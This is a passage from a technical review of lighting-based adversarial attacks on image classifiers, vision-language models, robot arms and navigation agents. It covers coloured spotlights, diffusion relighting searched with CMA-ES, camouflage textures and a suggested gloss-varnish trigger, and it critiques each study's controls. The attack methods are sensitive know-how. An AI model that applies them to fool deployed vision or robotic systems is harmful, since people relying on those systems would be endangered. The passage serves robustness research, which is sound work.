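For the test on a real robot, Watanabe and colleagues generated several candidate spotlights in the simulator, limited to red, green and blue light, and kept the one that worked best on the robot. Success at putting a red ball in a bin fell from 67.5% to zero in 40 attempts. With a second network, it fell from 77.5% to 25%. On a task that required telling a red ball from a blue one, the first network's success fell from 78.8% to 21.3%. These results are strong evidence that simple light chosen in a simulator can disrupt a real system, but they don't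 show that the search was necessary, because the real test didn't include a random spotlight for comparison. Training with random changes of saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, but not hue, raised success on the red-and-blue task under the spotlight to 88.8%.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, used a flashlight, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cutout to cast a triangle of light on everyday objects. They chose the triangle's position, size, shape and colour with an evolutionary search run on frames from a video of the object. Because they could not buy sheets in every colour, they photographed the available sheet with the target camera and started the search from the colour it recorded. They then filmed the lit object for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod.

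They report the share of misclassified frames for individual videos, not an overall rate. In the computed pictures, OpenAI's version of CLIP was the easiest of four networks to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest. In the videos, EVA-CLIP was among the networks fooled more often and OpenAI's version was fooled less often, but there may be too few videos to establish a real reversal. The computed triangle also differs from real light because it is a half-transparent patch of colour that hides part of the surface underneath, while a flashlight brightens each point in proportion to its albedo.

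### Where the photograph departs from the prediction

The cheek example from the ratio formula can show how much each kind of error changes the brightness of a single pixel. Suppose the old light was even, and the new light is even room light with a shading of 0.1 plus a lamp of strength 0.8 at 60 degrees to the estimated normal. The new shading is then $0.1+0.8\cos60^\circ=0.5$, and the predicted brightness is 0.25.

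| What the model gets wrong | Predicted | Photographed |
|---|---|---|
| The normal is really 70 degrees from the lamp | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| An old shadow that halved the light passes for dark skin | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| The nose blocks the lamp | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| The room light adds 0.3, not 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| The camera raises its exposure by half | 0.25 | 0.38 |

A ten-degree error in the surface normal darkens the cheek by a quarter, because the lamp's light arrives at a slant. Fitting the shape from photographs doesn't remove the problem. Han and colleagues had trouble reconstructing a potted plant, whose leaves hide one another. If an object moves slightly after the fit, the pattern lands in the wrong place, which can spoil the attack.

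In the ratio formula, an error in albedo cancels only if it is uniform. If the fit records a shadow as dark skin, for example, the picture keeps the dark patch after the real shadow has moved away. Very dark surfaces are also difficult, because a projected pattern changes the reflected light only a tenth as much at an albedo of 0.05 as at 0.5. Han and colleagues show a dark basketball as one of their failures.

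The missing cast shadow produces the largest error in the table. It probably also contributes to the gap in the robotic-arm test, because a small bulb casts a sharp shadow beside the nose that the nine-coefficient model omits. Watanabe and colleagues turned on shadows and reflections in their simulator so that the search could account for them.

Ambient light reduces the relative effect of any light the attacker adds. A 3,000-lumen projector spread over one square metre delivers 3,000 lux, while direct sunlight delivers about 100,000. In that sunlight, a pattern that varies the projector's light by 10% varies the total by only 0.3%, which is less than one intensity level. *SwitchPatch* (2025) shows this effect in practice with a printed pattern that becomes adversarial when someone shines a coloured flashlight on it. The paper reports that the attack worked better at night than by day and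 that its success rate was close to zero in strong light.

Automatic exposure can cancel a change in overall brightness almost completely. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, reduced the light in a room from 519 to 45 lux, but the average brightness of the pictures fell by only 3% on one camera and 19% on another. Four robot networks together succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light. Cowling points out that this doesn't mean the networks are robust to dark pictures, because they received hardly any. Exposure scales the whole picture, so it preserves the contrast between the lit and unlit sides of an object. That may be why the coloured spotlight still worked with automatic exposure and white balance switched on.

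How researchers take the photographs can matter as much as the light. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 ImageNet pictures and photographed them under five strengths of light, without any attack. With automatic exposure, classifiers averaged 53.9% accuracy on small prints and 87.6% on larger prints with the camera zoomed in. Over a range of manual exposure settings, accuracy on the small prints averaged 31.2%. An attack that did nothing would appear to succeed 46% of the time on the small prints with automatic exposure, unless the researchers first removed the pictures that the classifiers already got wrong.

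## Relighting photographs to fool vision-language models, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who want to change the light in a photograph usually have no 3D model of the scene and no access to its lamps. Since 2025, they have used diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. One of them, IC-Light, redraws a photograph under new light. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combined IC-Light with CMA-ES, the evolutionary search that Madan and colleagues had used on lamps, to attack vision-language models. These models learn from pictures together with text and can label a photograph, describe it or answer questions about it. On 300 photographs, optimized light lowered one model's accuracy from 97% to 46%. Random light from the same generator lowered it to 71%, so about half of the drop needed no optimization.

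### Three spots of light

The attack describes the light as a few soft, round spots in the plane of the picture. At image position $z$, the light is

$$F(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right),$$

where $(x_i,y_i)$ is the centre of spot $i$, $I_i$ its intensity and $r_i$ its radius. Liu, Ruan and colleagues used three spots, which makes 12 numbers. The intensity could range from 0.5 to 1 and the radius from 10 to 50, presumably in pixels. Two radii from its centre, a spot has faded to 14% of its peak.

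IC-Light receives the photograph and the light, compresses them into short numerical codes, removes noise from a new code in several steps and decodes the result into a relit photograph $X'$. The target, a version of CLIP, then compares this picture with 80 labels, such as "banana" and "fire hydrant". If $c_k$ is the cosine similarity between the picture and label $k$, the search looks for light that maximizes

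$$-\log\frac{e^{c_y}}{\sum_k e^{c_k}}-\alpha\,d(X,X')-\beta\sum_{i<j}\max(0,\ \delta-\|\Lambda_i-\Lambda_j\|).$$

The first term grows as the correct label $y$ becomes less probable. The second penalizes the distance $d$ between the features that another network extracts from the original and relit pictures. This penalty is meant to keep the relit picture natural. The last term keeps the spots apart, where $\Lambda_i$ holds the four numbers of spot $i$ and $\delta$ is 50. The weights are $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$. The published formula adds the two penalties instead of subtracting them, which would reward distorted pictures and overlapping spots, so the program presumably used the signs given here.

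CMA-ES sampled 20 lighting setups in each of up to 200 rounds, so it could relight one photograph up to 4,000 times. According to the supplement to *When Lighting Deceives*, this took about 40 minutes per photograph on one graphics card. The attack succeeded most often with two spots, although the main tests used three.

### What a relighting model leaves out

Liu, Ruan and colleagues call the spots point light sources, but a real point source has a position in the room. Suppose a lamp hangs one metre in front of a person's shoulder and a wall stands five metres behind the shoulder. The wall is six times as far from the lamp, so at the same angle to the light it receives 1/36 as much light as the shoulder. The two may be next to each other in the photograph, and a spot that covers both gives them almost the same value. IC-Light has to estimate the depth, the surface normals and the shadows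 from the picture.

IC-Light's training encourages plausible guesses. According to *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model learned to make its picture under two lights together agree with a blend of its pictures under each light alone, which is how real light adds up. But nothing enforces this rule on a new photograph, and a picture can obey it and still have a shadow in the wrong place.

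A diffusion model can also alter the object when it changes the light, because it generates every pixel anew. It may change the lettering on a box or the texture of fur, whereas a renderer can relight a 3D model without changing the object itself. To separate the effect of such changes from the effect of the light, one could run each photograph through IC-Light with light resembling the original and count the vision-language model's errors. Neither of the two attacks built on IC-Light includes this control.

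Gradients are also harder to obtain. Liu, Ruan and colleagues say they use CMA-ES because IC-Light is non-differentiable. That claim is too strong, since Yang and colleagues send gradients through the same model. Each denoising step is differentiable, but a program that differentiates through many steps must store or recompute all of them. Unless the program also keeps the random starting noise fixed, the same spots give a slightly different picture each time, and the search may favor a result that came from the noise rather than the lighting.

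### Original, random and optimized light

The 300 photographs came from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, ten for each of 30 kinds of object. For the question-answering models, the table gives the share of answers that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged correct.

| Model | Original | Random light | Optimized light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, labels | 97% | 71% | 46% |
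| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14, labels | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, labels | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, labels | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.6, questions | 64% | 50% | 43% |
| InstructBLIP, questions | 68% | 57% | 44% |
| OpenFlamingo, questions | 45% | 40% | 19% |

Random light accounts for between 36% and 62% of the drop in the four CLIP models and two thirds in LLaVA-1.6, but only a fifth in OpenFlamingo.

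The search also had far more attempts, if the random result comes from one light per photograph. Random light cost OpenCLIP about 27% of its correct answers. If every photograph were equally easy to flip, three random lights would be enough to fool it on

$$1-0.73^3\approx 61\%$$

of them, more than the 53% that a search through up to 4,000 lights achieved. So the photographs must differ greatly in how easily they flip. The best of several hundred random lights might come close to the optimized result, and this comparison is missing. The search may also have thrown away some of its successes, because the published algorithm ends by drawing one more light from the final distribution instead of returning the best light found.

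Liu, Ruan and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust to new lighting, and EVA-CLIP, the largest, did lose the least. But Meta-CLIP lost 34 points and OpenAI's CLIP lost 42, even though both use the same ViT-L/14 design, so size is not the only factor. Training data probably matters too.

The search never queried LLaVA or the other question-answering models. Liu, Ruan and colleagues optimized the photographs against a CLIP network, then tested them on these models, which use that network to process images. This is a rather easy form of transfer, since the attacker already knew a large component of the target. For LLaVA-1.6, the 7-point difference between random and optimized light could be due to chance if there was only one question per photograph. All the question-answering models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters and came out in 2024 or earlier, so much larger current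 models may behave differently.

Some answers counted as errors may have been right for the relit photograph. If the light has turned a yellow wall orange, "orange" is a reasonable answer to a question about its colour. A changed label can also be reasonable when a spot of light falls on a second object and leaves the first in the dark.

### Whether a person would still recognise the object

Liu, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate the pictures on a four-point scale for how natural they looked, whether the light was physically consistent and how likely it was that someone had manipulated them. The originals scored 3.65. Random relighting lowered the average to between 2.24 and 2.56, depending on the model under attack, and optimized relighting to between 2.11 and 2.17. Most of the drop therefore came from relighting itself rather than from optimizing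 the light. Relighting may well have damaged pictures that score this low, so some of the failures may come from lost detail instead of unfamiliar light.

However, a picture can score low even if its object is still recognisable. For comparison, Liu, Ruan and colleagues ran an earlier attack that adds patches of natural-looking light. Its pictures scored between 2.07 and 2.32, about as low as the relit ones, but it lowered the CLIP models' accuracy by at most 3 points. That attack leaves most of the picture unchanged, so the picture may look odd while the object stays visible.

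Only a test with human viewers can settle the question, and there was none. Showing people the relit photographs that fooled a model, along with the same 80 labels, would have been a small addition to the 200 hours of graphics-card time needed for one search on all 300 photographs. There was no camera test either, and one would be hard to design because the spots do not determine where in the room to put a lamp.

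Zhao and colleagues used the same 300 photographs to test a digital version of their attack, which adds the coloured triangle of light that they later cast with a flashlight. With the triangle, accuracy fell to 29% for OpenCLIP, 23% for Meta-CLIP, 36% for EVA-CLIP and 11% for OpenAI's CLIP. The largest triangle their limits allow covers only about 4% of a 640 by 480 pixel picture. This small, strongly coloured shape lowered accuracy much more than relighting the whole scene did, especially for EVA-CLIP, which still scored 84% under optimized relighting. The triangle has sharp edges and partly obscures what is under it, while relighting normally does neither. The search for the triangle could also try up to 10,000 candidates, two and a half times as many as the search for the spots.

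### Gradients through the relighting model

Yang and colleagues published a second attack with IC-Light two months later. They replaced the spots with a lighting image that fades from one colour to another in a chosen direction, and found the adversarial version in three steps:

1. ChatGPT looks at the photograph and proposes the two colours and the direction.
2. A gradient search adjusts the colours and the balance between them, using the sign of each derivative.
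3. A further gradient search edits the lighting image itself, pixel by pixel. In each round it resizes the image to five different sizes, relights the photograph with each and adds up the gradients.

The objective rewards wrong text from the target model and also rewards similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the original and the relit picture.

After the second step, the light is still a smooth fade between two colours, which a pair of stage lamps could roughly imitate. After the third, the lighting image can contain any pattern, much like an image sent to a projector. Yang and colleagues measured the steps separately on 1,000 COCO photographs, using the captioning model BLIP-2. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption with several written by people and gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

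| What the search may change | Caption score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, original photograph | 1.330 |
| Colours and balance | 1.136 |
| Pixels of the lighting image | 0.868 |
| Both | 0.811 |

Adjusting the colours and balance alone produced 37% of the full drop, and editing the pixels alone produced 89%. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from editing pixels, which ordinary lamps cannot do. The 37% also includes any drop that IC-Light causes without a search. The size of that drop is unknown because Yang and colleagues report no score for relighting with unoptimized colours. Starting from random colours instead of ChatGPT's choice made little difference, with a final score of 0.829 instead of 0.811.

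On questions about COCO photographs, the full attack lowered the accuracy of BLIP, an earlier version of the same model, from 86.5% to 58.3%. An older attack that exaggerates edges and fine detail lowered it almost as far, to 58.5%, but it visibly altered the pictures.

The instructions to ChatGPT give another reason to doubt that people could easily read the relit pictures. They specify light that will "effectively obscure the details in the image" and permit dark colours, including black. An attack that starts this way may hide the object from people as well as from models. Yang and colleagues checked the pictures with NIQE, an automatic quality score in which lower is better, rather than with human viewers. Relighting improved the score from 9.52 to 8.35 in the captioning test on BLIP-2, but worsened it from 5.79 to 9.78 in the test on BLIP. Because the score moved in opposite directions,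 it is hard to conclude much from it about human perception.

### Light as the attack, and light as the weather

Few recent attacks that use a proper renderer have adjusted the light. Only two of the 24 attacks in the survey by Hull and colleagues do so, those of Zeng and colleagues and of Liu, Tao and colleagues. Texture was a more common target, as were shape, with 7 works, and the object's pose, with 5. The count of two is somewhat low because it leaves out Jain and colleagues and Madan and colleagues, who also changed the light in a differentiable renderer. The survey also treats colour and reflectance as one category, so it doesn't show how many attacks changed gloss.

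Light does appear in many other attacks, but in a different role. Let $T$ be the texture on an object, $U$ the light, $r$ the renderer and $f$ the model under attack. An attack on the light keeps the texture fixed and solves

$$\max_U\ L\big(f(r(T,U)),\,y\big).$$

A typical camouflage attack instead solves

$$\max_T\ \mathbb E_{U}\Big[L\big(f(r(T,U)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over a range of lights that the attacker expects to meet. A high success rate there means that the paint keeps working when the weather changes. It says nothing about how often a change of weather would fool the model if nobody had painted the object.

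In *Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems* (2025), Nder and Hedna attack a classifier that tells whether a lorry trailer is empty, half full or full. They trained the classifier on rendered scenes with varied lighting, cameras and cargo, then used Mitsuba 3, a differentiable ray tracer, to optimize a patch inside the trailer. The attacker in their scenario can place the patch but cannot change the lamps. The patch made empty trailers look full in 84.94% of cases and full ones look empty in 30.32%. For patches optimized by pasting them onto finished pictures, without shadows or bounced light, the rates were only 26.51% and 10.11%. Optimizing patches under realistic light therefore seems to make them much more effective, at least in simulation. Nder and Hedna did not print any of the patches, and they do not break the results down by lighting.

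Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, tried to combine such gradients with the realism of a game engine. Their system, UNDREAM, renders a scene in Unreal Engine, which can simulate rain, darkness and moving objects but doesn't compute derivatives. It runs the model on the rendered images, passes the gradient to a copy of the scene in Mitsuba, updates the texture there and returns it to Unreal. With no effective limit on the texture, the attack lowered one detector's accuracy from 100% to 9.5%. The user can choose sunny, cloudy, dark or rainy conditions, but the optimizer changes only the texture.

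Its successor, *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), extends the testing to nine kinds of weather and light. It sampled 100 of the 5,400 possible combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack algorithm. In 14 of these, the detector could not find the object even before the attack. Weather and camera path together caused these failures, so 14% is not the failure rate for light alone. The optimized texture hid the object in 40 of the other 86. Weather did not significantly affect that rate, but the program had optimized each texture for the weather in which it was tested.

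One of their smaller experiments says more about light. They gave the same car several kinds of paint and measured how well a detector found it from a fixed, raised camera. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Paint | Noon | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| FCA, a published camouflage | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ALLUDE's own camouflage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

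Neither darkness alone nor random paint at noon ever hid the car, but random paint in darkness hid it almost completely. Attackers and testers who vary only the lighting or only the paint would miss this. Claims of weather-proof camouflage also need careful reading, because a pattern that works at night may work no better than random noise. In the table, only the noon result shows that optimizing the pattern helped.

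### What the same tools could do with light and gloss

ALLUDE's weather could easily be turned into an attack. The time of day comes mainly from one distant light with an adjustable angle, colour and strength, so a search would have to choose only about six numbers. CMA-ES could choose them from Unreal's rendered images without derivatives, and the results would include cast shadows, bounced light and fog. The search could be restricted to real skies, as Liu, Tao and colleagues did with their three-number daylight model. A random search over the same range would also give the ordinary error rate.

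Mitsuba can compute the gradient of a picture with respect to its lamps, but the conversion that Phute, Hull and colleagues describe carries over the positions of the object and the camera. For an attack that optimizes the light, the lamps in the Mitsuba copy would also have to match those in Unreal, because otherwise the gradient would be computed for a different scene.

Gloss is a larger gap in the research, because most work on materials since the first experiment of Zeng and colleagues has used physical reflectance models to design better paint. A typical example is *R-PGA*, which stores the light and the surface colour separately to keep the camouflage stable from one view to the next. Ordinary Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small soft blobs, stores the light and colour together, so a pattern can look different from different sides for no physical reason. *Towards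 Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) likewise designs camouflage with a renderer that includes a BRDF, direct light and reflections from the surroundings. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) uses a differentiable renderer only for the painted vehicle, because such renderers often simplify the physics to obtain gradients. It renders the vehicle in its original paint with a more realistic program and merges the two pictures with masks.

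An attack on gloss would leave the colour alone and change the roughness from point to point, for example with patches of matte and shiny varnish. In GGX, a common model of rough surfaces, a parameter $\alpha$ sets the width of the highlight, and the density of tiny facets that face exactly the right way is

$$D_{\max}=\frac{1}{\pi\alpha^2}.$$

Lowering the roughness $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 makes a highlight about four times as bright at its centre and roughly half as wide, but changes very little away from the highlight. A varnish pattern might therefore be almost invisible under an overcast sky and stand out in direct sun, and it would shift as the camera moved. It would be poor general camouflage but possibly a good trigger for one time of day. Mitsuba can already compute the derivatives for roughness, but ALLUDE adjusts only the base colour for all ten objects.

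### Robots under changing light

Attacks on robots have come closest to using ordinary lighting. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness: A Black-box Framework* tests attacks on agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The attacker either keeps the indoor lights at one strength for the whole journey or switches them on or off at critical moments. Both kinds of attack made two current navigation models fail more often and take less efficient routes. Anyone in a building can switch a lamp. An attacker can also time the change, which isn't possible with a single photograph, and one wrong turn can spoil the rest of the journey.

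Watanabe and colleagues also found that random light can greatly reduce a robot arm's success. In simulation, they tested two sets of tasks besides the one described earlier. Success fell from 89.4% to 7.8% under random spotlights in one set and from 58.4% to 22.4% in the other. The optimized spotlight reduced it to zero in both.

Their defence experiments show that a network can seem robust to changes in light when it has actually learned to ignore colour. They retrained the network on pictures with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. In simulation, the optimized spotlight then lowered its success rate by at most 3 percentage points. However, the network still succeeded in up to 90.5% of attempts when its pictures were converted to grey, and on the real red-and-blue task it managed at most 48.8% under normal light, compared with 78.8% for the original network.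 The version trained without changes of hue reached 95.0%.
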